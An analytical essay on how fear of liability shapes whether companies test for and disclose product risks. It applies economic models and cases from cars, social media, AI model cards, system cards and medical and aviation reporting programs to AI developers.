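*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) concludes that it is rational for manufacturers not to research whether their products are toxic. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after using a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it does none, probably nobody else will, and the claim fails. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has supplied the missing evidence. Courts also don't reliably protect a manufacturer that ran an exemplary testing program. Wagner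 points out that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research at all.

That figure fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because toxicity research is also expensive and the law often didn't require it. Wagner only partly blames the liability rules. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), argues that many companies, especially in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need.

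Wagner's argument applies much better to some AI failures than to others. Wagner limits it to harms that appear late and are hard to trace, and notes that it may not hold where an injury follows immediately. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient goes to the hospital that night, the chat log shows what happened, and the developer gains little by not having researched the risk. But if a chatbot makes a small share of its users slightly more depressed over several years, no single log will show it. The developer's own comparison of many users may then be the only good evidence, and the argument applies almost unchanged.

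*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines the related question of whether the law should make companies reveal what they learn. Once a company has test results, its customers are better off seeing them. But a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Customers will distrust its silence, but they can't tell whether it found a danger or never tested.

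Suppose a developer expects to earn $25 million if customers know its model is safe, $9 million if they know it is dangerous, and $16 million if they don't know. It thinks a test is equally likely to give either result. If it must publish the result, testing raises its expected earnings from $16 million to $17 million, so it will pay at most $1 million for the test. If it can hide a bad result, and customers assume that a silent company hasn't tested, its expected earnings rise to $20.5 million and it will pay up to $4.5 million. It would therefore run a $2 million test only if disclosure were voluntary.

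Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because companies hide more bad news when disclosure is voluntary but may also produce more good news. The same holds under negligence, since the companies in their model always take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the choice of rule makes no difference, because customers are fully compensated and have no reason to care about the risk. Full compensation is a more realistic assumption for a broken appliance than for a death.

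A large AI developer also cannot stay silent as easily as the companies in the model, because everyone knows it tests its products. If one system card reports scores for conversations about self-harm and the next omits them, readers will suspect that the scores got worse. The model also leaves out rules that compel testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also require disclosure. The EU's rules for the largest AI models approximate this by requiring both tests and reports.

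### An example with four policies

Suppose a developer suspects that its new chatbot has a failure that could seriously injure one user. If a court holds the developer liable, the developer will owe $10 million in compensation, plus $30 million if the jury awards punitive damages. The developer can launch without testing, or it can test and then fix the failure, leave it, or warn users.

The figures below are invented. The chances of liability and of punitive damages are both for cases where an injury has happened.

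| Policy | Cost of the test and any fix | Chance of injury | Chance of liability | Chance of punitive damages | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | 10% | 50% | 5% | $650,000 |
| Test and fix | $200,000 | 4% | 40% | 5% | $420,000 |
| Test and leave unfixed | $50,000 | 10% | 80% | 40% | $2,050,000 |
| Test and warn | $50,000 | 7% | 50% | 10% | $610,000 |

For the developer that doesn't test, an injury would cost $6.5 million on average (50% × $10 million + 5% × $30 million). The chance of an injury is 10%, so the expected cost is $650,000. The other rows use the same calculation and add the cost of the test and any fix.

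Testing for the failure and fixing it costs the least, while testing and doing nothing costs by far the most, because the test report makes both kinds of award much more likely. A developer that expects a cheap fix should therefore test, despite any fear of creating evidence.

If the fix would cost $5 million, the developer's best choice after testing is to warn users, but testing and then warning costs only $40,000 less than not testing. That advantage disappears if the warning drives away $100,000 worth of business, or if it reduces the chance of injury only to 8%. A warning may do little for a teenager in distress, for instance. Without a useful warning, testing would be worthwhile only if the developer were about 86% sure of finding a cheap fix. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest when the developer could find a failure but couldn't fix it cheaply.

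The result depends heavily on how courts treat a developer that doesn't test. If the chance of punitive damages for not testing rises from 5% to 10%, because jurors suspect wilful blindness, not testing costs $800,000 and warning users is clearly better. The result also depends on how courts treat a developer that recorded good reasons for leaving a failure unfixed. If those reasons cut its chance of liability to 60% and its chance of punitive damages to 5%, testing and leaving the failure costs $800,000 rather than $2,050,000. Not testing would still save the developer $150,000 if the chance of punitive damages for it stayed at 5%, but a small commercial benefit from the test could outweigh the saving.

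The largest AI companies have more reason to test than the example suggests. If the developer had ten times as many users, it would expect about one injury instead of facing a 10% chance of one. Testing and fixing the failure would then be worthwhile at a total cost of up to $4.3 million, rather than $430,000.

Changing who pays, or for what, can reverse the ranking.

| Policy | Original example | Strict liability, no punitive damages | Insurer pays all compensation |
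|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $650,000 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Test and fix | $420,000 | $600,000 | $260,000 |
| Test and leave unfixed | $2,050,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Test and warn | $610,000 | $750,000 | $260,000 |

In the strict liability column, the developer pays $10 million for each injury and nothing more. Having a report of an unfixed failure therefore costs it only the $50,000 it spent on the test, as Shavell's result would suggest. If it warns users, it saves $250,000 compared with not testing. The EU's product liability directive is closer to this rule than US negligence law is.

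In the insurance column, an insurer covers compensation and charges the same premium whatever the developer does. The developer pays only for tests, fixes and punitive damages, so it spends the least by not testing, even though a cheap fix is available. Bajtelsmit and Thistle reach a similar result in a different model, where a company that learns its activity is dangerous faces higher costs, while one that stays ignorant can insure against both an accident and the possibility that its activity is dangerous. In both cases, the incentive not to test weakens if insurers examine a developer's testing before setting its premium.

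The example leaves out most of the reasons developers test. They also need the results to improve the model, win business customers and satisfy regulators. So the example can show which failures a company is tempted to ignore, but not how often companies ignore them.

### The words General Motors told engineers to avoid

In 2008, General Motors trained engineers in how to write about safety problems. NHTSA (2014), the US auto safety regulator, released the slides, which told engineers to "write smart" and to imagine how they would react if their words appeared in a major newspaper. The slides included examples from rival carmakers. In one, a DaimlerChrysler memo that a plaintiff's lawyers had used at trial, a manager worried that a survey would give "product liability credence" to a theory the company had long ignored.

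CNN (2014) reported that the training also listed words to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap," "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus," but the list also included ordinary words such as "safety," "serious" and "defect." Engineers were supposed to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective, and to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter." GM said it banned the words because they were vague. It preferred specific descriptions, such as that windshield wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes.

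That advice is sound, since an engineer can do more with a description of the wipers than with a comparison to the Titanic. But it doesn't explain the ban on "defect," a word with legal consequences. Under federal law, a carmaker that decides a vehicle has a safety-related defect must notify the regulator within five working days. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), then acting head of NHTSA, said the list discouraged words that engineers needed to raise a suspected problem with their superiors.

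The slides became public because GM had been slow to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the power while the car was moving and stop the airbags from deploying. The recall eventually covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States, and CNN reported that it was tied to 13 deaths. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty, for failing to report the defect in time. The order also required GM to train employees in better documentation and to disavow some statements in the slides, though the penalty was not for the word list.

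Judging by GM's choice of examples, lawsuits almost certainly influenced its advice on writing, as did concern for its reputation. It's much less clear that the advice delayed the recall. Friedman said only that the training could have compounded GM's problems, and he described a September 2012 email in which an engineer explained the danger plainly. GM's engineers, investigators and lawyers all knew about the defect, but its executives didn't agree to report it until January 2014. In the slides, GM also told engineers to make sure any risks they identified were "addressed and closed out." Nothing in the slides suggests that GM ran fewer tests.

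### Meta's research after the leaks

Meta's lawyers gave its researchers similar advice about wording. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. About six weeks later, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, according to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that Meta had suggested researchers could reduce the risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege might protect their messages, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant."

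The timing is good evidence that the leak prompted the new rules. It is weaker evidence that fear of liability was the reason, because Haugen's documents led to newspaper stories and congressional hearings as well as lawsuits. But involving lawyers to obtain privilege makes sense mainly as protection against lawsuits and investigations, since privilege doesn't stop an employee from leaking a document.

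The employees also accused Meta of suppressing research on children's safety in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, the former researcher whose testimony Meta later tried to limit, said he was told to delete a recording in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta replied that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. The privacy rule is real and could explain some deletions. The approvals show that research on these subjects continued, but Meta didn't say how many studies it had rejected, or what its lawyers had removed from the ones it approved.

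Meta had also stopped a sensitive project before the leak. In 2020, it worked on a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Meta ended the work because it disliked the result. Meta says the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them might report feeling better without it. That criticism is reasonable, because participants knew they had stopped using the product. But Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted an answer, though worry about lawsuits would have been a good reason not to.

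The 2026 verdicts gave Meta and its competitors another reason for caution, because jurors in both trials saw internal documents about young users. But not all published legal advice favored writing less. Crowell & Moring told companies to record the reasoning behind their design decisions. A company could follow that advice and still commission fewer studies of whether its product hurts people. Meta doesn't publish a list of the studies it starts, drops or changes, so outsiders can't measure whether the verdicts have reduced its research.

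### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers' openness out of 100 since 2023. It is the best-known measure of disclosure in the industry, and its average score rose and then fell.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information on 100 indicators |
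| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators and stricter standards |

Both changes partly reflect how the researchers scored the companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, but companies could now supply information they had never published. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. OpenAI gained one point, while AI21 Labs gained 50. Some of the gains came from new disclosure, and some came from information that the researchers had missed or couldn't find the first time.

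The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they required more for adequate disclosure. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been just under 50, so they account for about half of the 18-point fall. The stricter standards probably account for some of the rest.

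Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that of Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. Changes in ranking are more informative than changes in score, since every company faced the same standards in a given year. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first.

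Fear of injury lawsuits doesn't explain this pattern very well. The 2025 edition came out in December, when families had begun to sue over chatbots but most of the state lawsuits had not yet been filed. The index also covers much more than failures, so a company can lose many points without hiding any safety tests. One of the original indicators, for example, was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid to people who label data.

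IBM scored 95 in the same year that xAI scored 14, though both are American companies subject to much the same liability law. IBM sells mostly to businesses, which want documentation before they buy. It also has less reason to fear lawsuits over a teenager's death than a company with a popular consumer chatbot. Customer demand and lower legal exposure could each explain IBM's high score, and the index can't separate their effects.

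For training data, copyright suits may matter more. Authors and publishers have sued several developers, and a developer that lists its sources makes such suits easier to bring. But developers also treat their data as a trade secret. According to NTIA, Meta had stopped listing its sources in detail by the time it released LLaMA 2 in 2023. Both competition and fear of copyright claims would have given Meta reason to stop.

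### Model cards on Hugging Face

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, is the largest study of model cards. It covers a very different group of developers: the companies, universities and hobbyists who share models on Hugging Face. The researchers collected every card available there in July 2024. Of about 766,000 models, 461,181 had a card. The researchers searched these cards for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, and found them in 64,116, or 14%.

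Even among the cards with a risk section, about 85% contained no substantive information on risk, usually because the developer had left Hugging Face's default text in place. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections. After removing the duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with distinct risk content, about 1 in 170 of all the cards.

The same method gave similar results for an October 2022 collection, in which 17% of 32,111 cards had a risk section and 95% of those sections were duplicates. Between the two dates, the share of cards with original risk content fell from about 1% to 0.6% while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, probably because many of the new cards came from people uploading modified copies of existing models.

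A lawyer for a company worried about being sued would delete a model card's default text or replace it with a broad disclaimer. A developer who leaves it untouched probably hasn't thought about the section. Most people who upload a model also have little money and few users, so they are unlikely to be sued. Neglect and the cost of testing explain these unedited cards much better than fear of liability does.

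The cards that do describe risks concentrate on technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which leaves a gap that matters for the largest developers too. Rao and colleagues compared the cards with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of real incidents but got little attention in the cards. Academic researchers' lists of AI risks had the same gap. Academics have little to fear from product liability suits, so this suggests that developers overlooked these harms because such harms depend on how people behave, which is hard to predict from a test.

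### Late and missing system cards

Large developers have the most to lose in court, so their missing documents are more revealing. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model publicly available, and British lawmakers later accused it of breaking a public commitment. Google described the first release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

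Google's delay looks more like a scheduling problem than legal caution. A lawyer who thought the card was dangerous would have wanted to cut it down or keep it unpublished. Publishing it three weeks late gave plaintiffs the same document and an embarrassing gap. In 2025, developers were releasing models within days of one another, and the tests and writing take time. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 also makes sense on grounds of cost, though the decision left users of a widely available product with less information.

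The case of Llama 4 is less clear. Meta knew better than any other developer how plaintiffs could use its research against it, and it was defending copyright suits over the books it had used to train earlier models. But it was already facing both kinds of lawsuit in 2024, when it published a long technical report on Llama 3. By 2025 Meta was under more competitive pressure, and a detailed report would have helped rivals copy its methods. No public document shows which of these reasons was decisive.

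Missing cards should be rarer now, at least for the largest developers, because SB 53 requires a release report for each new model. Publishing one is therefore only weak evidence that a company isn't afraid of lawsuits. What the company includes beyond the legal minimum is stronger evidence of whether it is.

### Anthropic's redactions

Developers can also limit what outside testers publish. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers speed up.

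Anthropic's reason is plausible. Details of how a company sped up its research would be valuable to competitors, and a company worried about the pace of AI development has a safety reason to keep them private. Charnock and colleagues had raised the same concern about disclosing developers' internal use of models, warning that a company that reveals a large shift of computing power toward its own research could push its rivals to do the same. They also noted that details of safeguards could help attackers, or the models themselves, evade those safeguards.

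Liability could have played a part. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers had reason to worry about any statement that might conflict with its securities filings. But METR published its main estimate and a separate finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A plaintiff could use that criticism more easily than the technical evidence behind it. If Anthropic's main aim had been to avoid creating evidence for investors, it would have had little reason to let METR in at all.

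The redactions still have a drawback, because readers must trust METR's judgment without being able to check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement. How well it works depends on whether the outsider can criticize the company freely, and METR evidently could here.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

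The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have sent something the policies didn't allow him to share. AI companies have good reasons to control sensitive information, since rivals and foreign governments want it. It's also possible that OpenAI enforced a vague rule more strictly because it disliked what METR was learning. Deciding between these explanations would require the policies, the messages, and examples of how OpenAI treated other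 employees who broke the same rules. The public has seen none of these in full.

The dismissals are poor evidence that liability discourages disclosure, because neither side has said that fear of lawsuits led to them. But a researcher who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside evaluator may still share less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, unless the company explains clearly what they did wrong. SB 53 offers limited help, because its whistleblower protection covers reports to government authorities and to people with authority inside the company, but not ordinary communication with an outside evaluator.

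### System cards during the lawsuits

If lawsuits were greatly reducing disclosure, the effect should be visible in the system cards of the companies sued most. OpenAI has been the main target since the Raine family sued in August 2025, and by mid-October 2026 other families and nine states had also sued. Over the same period, OpenAI published more about the failure at the center of the Raine case, including the baseline tests of October 2025 and the tests of long conversations in the Astra card.

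The law doesn't fully explain these disclosures, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act required OpenAI to publish its mental health scores. OpenAI published them even though plaintiffs had already quoted the GPT-5 system card against it. Other cards from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also reported some results that had worsened.

Lawsuits may even have encouraged some of these tests. After the Raine suit, OpenAI needed to show regulators, parents and future juries that it was dealing with long conversations, and in the four-policy example a company in that position gains by testing and fixing. Public criticism and OpenAI's own concern for its users would have pushed it the same way. OpenAI was evidently already working on the problem when the family sued, because it published its blog post about the weakness that same day.

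A smaller chilling effect could exist inside these long documents. OpenAI chooses which failures to test, which older models to include for comparison, and how precisely to describe a result. It could drop an awkward test from a card of more than 70 pages without most readers noticing, and it would be most likely to drop tests for failures it couldn't easily fix. Comparing the published cards with earlier drafts would reveal what was left out. The families suing in San Francisco can ask for those drafts in discovery, and if the court makes any of them public, they would be much better evidence of whether a chilling effect exists than the length of the cards.

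## What legal protection for disclosure achieved in medicine, aviation and other fields

US law gives AI developers very little protection when they report their own failures, so their behavior can't show whether protection would lead them to report more. Doctors, pilots, highway departments, factories and listed companies have had such protection for years, though the rules differ a good deal in what they protect and from whom.

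| Rule | What it protects | Who can't use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State apology laws | A doctor's apology to a patient | The patient, at a malpractice trial | Many cover sympathy but not admissions of fault |
| Patient safety privilege (2005) | Analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization | Plaintiffs, regulators and disciplinary boards | Doesn't cover medical records or other original records |
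| NASA's aviation reports (1976) | The reporter's identity, and relief from penalties | The aviation regulator | Excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations |
| Accident-board reports | The board's findings on an air crash | Anyone suing for damages | Doesn't cover investigators' factual reports |
| Road hazard data (1987) | Data gathered to obtain federal safety money | Anyone suing over a crash | Doesn't cover the police's own copy of a crash report |
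| EPA audit policy (1995) | Companies that report their own violations | The EPA, when it sets penalties | Excludes repeated violations and serious harm |
| Securities forecasts (1995) | Forecasts that come with meaningful warnings | Investors who sue | Excludes initial public offerings and statements of existing fact |
| Cybersecurity sharing (2015) | Technical details of threats | Private plaintiffs and, for most purposes, regulators | Companies must first remove unrelated personal information |

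Researchers have studied some of these rules closely and others hardly at all. Even where they counted reports before and after a rule took effect, something other than the rule may have caused any change, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

### Michigan's disclosure program

The best-known medical example, at the University of Michigan Health System, didn't depend on a new law. Until July 2001, the health system usually gave malpractice claims to its defense lawyers. It then began investigating claims itself, admitting fault and offering compensation when it found a medical error, and otherwise explaining its conclusion and defending against the claim. By February 2003, it had combined the program with its safety work and was also investigating injuries that its staff reported.

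*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared a health system's records from before and after it adopted a program for disclosing medical errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims each month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits each month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
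| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue. Some researchers had predicted that costs would rise, because a hospital that admits an error alerts patients to claims they might never have thought of bringing.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't prove that the program caused the fall. Michigan had limited some malpractice damages in 1994 and begun requiring six months' notice before a suit, and claims fell across the state in the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues point out that costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the health system's forecasts. That is some evidence for the program, but a forecast based largely on past claims could also have been too high because claims were falling statewide.

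Staff reported 15,650 incidents to the risk managers in fiscal year 2008, compared with 2,660 in 2001. But reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, so the program didn't start the increase. It evidently didn't deter staff from reporting either, even though a report could now lead to an admission of fault. This may be partly because the health system usually settled in its own name, which kept most individual doctors out of the federal database of malpractice payments.

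The health system also paid fewer patients, about 32 a year compared with 53 before. This could be because care became safer, because patients were satisfied with an honest explanation, or because staff didn't disclose every error. The study couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the last would make the savings much less attractive. Because the program combined disclosure with offers of money, the results don't show what happens when an organization admits a failure and then refuses to pay.

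A later study in Massachusetts did have a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a similar program with others that didn't. New claims and legal defense costs trended better at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) argue in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* that the analysis has three serious statistical flaws. They say two of the journal's reviewers agreed, but the journal offered to print only a short letter alongside a rebuttal. This dispute makes the Massachusetts result less certain than the study's design suggests.

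A separate study of the Massachusetts program by Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that 91% of the events the program handled didn't qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. None of this shows that patients became safer, and Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reported that experts still wanted evidence of a direct link to patient safety.

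### Apology laws

By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had tried to encourage doctors to be candid by passing laws that stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Connecticut's law covers even an admission of fault, while many others cover only expressions of sympathy. Supporters argued that doctors stay silent because they fear lawsuits, and that patients sue partly because the silence makes them angry.

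*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared changes in states that passed apology laws with changes over the same period in states that hadn't. Cases involving the most severe injuries settled 19 to 20% faster under an apology law, and the payments were $58,000 to $73,000 lower. A companion paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, estimated an average reduction of $32,000 per case. Ho and Liu had no record of actual apologies, so they assumed that the laws led doctors to apologize more often.

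McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about apology laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. They used eight years of claims records from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws had no substantial effect for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for other doctors they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

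They attribute the difference to what patients already know. Someone who wakes up from an operation with a new injury probably suspects a mistake. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may suspect nothing until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient has heard it and can hire a lawyer to find other evidence.

Differences in the data help explain the disagreement. Ho and Liu used the federal database of malpractice payments, which omits claims that ended without a payment. They found more paid claims after the laws passed, especially for severe injuries, and attributed the increase to faster settlement. More lawsuits could have produced a similar pattern in the first few years. McMichael and colleagues' data included unpaid claims, so they are better for judging whether patients sued more, but results from a single specialty may not apply to all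 doctors. Ho and Liu also found almost no effect on malpractice insurance premiums, which makes large overall savings less likely.

The laws don't seem to have made doctors practice less defensively either. *The Failure of 'Sorry'* (McMichael, 2017) examined more than 16 million hospital stays for heart attack patients and found that the laws increased the use of medical resources.

### Doctors in Canada and the United States

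*US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in Missouri, Washington State and Canada. The comparison tests whether fear of lawsuits is the main reason doctors stay silent about errors. If it is, Canadian doctors should be much more open, because patients sue less often in Canada.

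The answers were similar in both countries. 98% of the doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, but 74% thought it would be very difficult, and only 58% had ever done it. Doctors' estimates of their chance of being sued were not associated with their support for disclosure. The odds of stronger support were 43% higher among Canadian doctors and 47% higher among doctors working outside private practice, so the legal climate was at most one of several influences.

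In a companion survey, *Choosing Your Words Carefully*, doctors described what they would say to a patient after a particular error. Canadian doctors would disclose more. Fifty-one percent of doctors would explicitly mention an error that the patient was likely to notice, compared with 32% for a less apparent one. The reverse would be safer, because patients most need to be told about the errors they are unlikely to notice themselves.

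Both surveys recorded what doctors said they believed or would do, and doctors may overstate their honesty. Canada also differs from the United States in ways other than malpractice law. Still, the surveys suggest that removing the legal risk would not be enough to make doctors open.

### The patient safety privilege

Congress gave hospitals much stronger protection in 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies such reports and advises its members. Under the U.S. Code, the analysis is privileged in civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings. A court can admit it in a criminal case only if a judge first reviews it privately and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The law also bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

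The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or any other document that exists separately from the reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the organization. A patient who received the wrong drug can still use the record to prove it, but can't obtain the hospital's analysis of why it happened.

The results have been mixed. More than half of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organization by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Congress also wanted a national database to combine these organizations' reports, but that effort has largely failed. According to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, the database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while a single organization collected about 500,000 a year. Only 3 of the 44 organizations known to work with hospitals contributed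 to the database that year.

One reason was distrust of the privilege. State courts have interpreted it differently, and some hospitals worried that Medicare officials would see their reports and punish them. Other obstacles were practical rather than legal. The database accepts reports in only one format, which about half of the organizations use, and its published analyses are often too general to help a hospital prevent anything. The inspector general identified these problems by interviewing five organizations and four hospitals, too few to show which problems mattered most. Experts at a patient advocacy group also alleged that some hospitals use the privilege to hide errors from patients and their families.

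The agency in charge has since clarified how it protects the data, a recommendation that HHS OIG marked as implemented in March 2026. The share of hospitalized Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only slightly, from 27% in 2008, when the organizations began work, to 25% in 2018.

A privilege could have only a limited effect if hospital staff don't think an injury is something they should report. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported that hospitals' incident systems had captured only 14% of the injuries the inspector general identified in a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Staff hadn't thought that another 61% were the kind of event they should report. The remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

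Those explanations came from hospital administrators, who might not have mentioned a fear of lawsuits. Fear could explain some of the 25%, but it doesn't explain the 61% well, because staff who don't recognize an event as reportable have no reason to fear reporting it. HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), again found that hospitals often defined harm too narrowly. The actual improvement is probably smaller than the rise from 14% to about half suggests, because the later review also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance.

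### NASA's aviation reports

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain, but their warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. The agency soon realized that pilots wouldn't trust it because it could suspend their licenses, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. So it asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the system. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

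Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, flies at the wrong altitude and reports the mistake on a NASA form. NASA stamps the strip of the form that has the pilot's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts then remove any other details that could identify the people involved. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But the pilot can produce the receipt, and the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if the case meets the four conditions in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

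- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so its aviation reporting system deals mainly with near misses and other mistakes that hurt nobody. The system protects pilots from action by the regulator, but does not take away a passenger's right to sue.

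NASA has received more than 2 million reports, according to its page on the *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, put the 2025 average at about 11,000 a month. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA. Pilots trust the system, and the waiver gives them a personal reason to use it. Without that reason, many might not report their mistakes.

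The number of reports can't show how much safer flying became as a result. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise could mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. AIN described the same problem at a separate program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, where reports fell during 2025. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might have been reporting fewer of the problems they saw. The effect of reporting is also hard to separate from the great improvements in airliners, pilot training and air traffic control since 1976, because no comparable national group of pilots had those improvements without a reporting system.

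### Evidence after a crash

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report in court. That report includes the board's conclusion about the probable cause. The board's regulations distinguish it from the investigators' factual reports, which the parties can use. A victim's family can therefore show a jury the measurements from the wreckage but must hire experts to interpret them.

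The rule keeps the board from becoming a witness in every lawsuit, and may make airlines and manufacturers less wary of helping it. Its effect on their cooperation is hard to measure, because a version of the rule has been in federal law since the 1930s and the board can compel companies to provide evidence.

Road safety data have similar protection, for a reason much closer to the worries of AI developers. In 1973, Congress began paying states to fix dangerous roads, on the condition that they survey their roads and rank the hazards. States objected that injured drivers would use the lists to prove that officials had known about a hazard and left it in place. States couldn't repair every road at once, so a more thorough survey would expose them to more lawsuits. In 1987, Congress barred this material from being used as evidence in crash lawsuits, and it later protected the material from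 discovery as well.

The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died in a collision at an intersection in Washington State. The county's first request for federal money to improve the intersection was refused before the collision, and its second succeeded three weeks after her death. Guillen wanted the county's records of earlier crashes there, and the county argued that the rule protected them.

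The Court held that the rule covers records an agency compiled or collected to seek the federal money, not records that another agency made for a different purpose and still holds. If a sheriff writes a crash report for law enforcement, an injured driver can get it from the sheriff, but not from the public works department that collected a copy for its funding application. Guillen could still try to prove that the intersection was dangerous, though he would find it harder to prove that the county's road engineers had recognized the danger.

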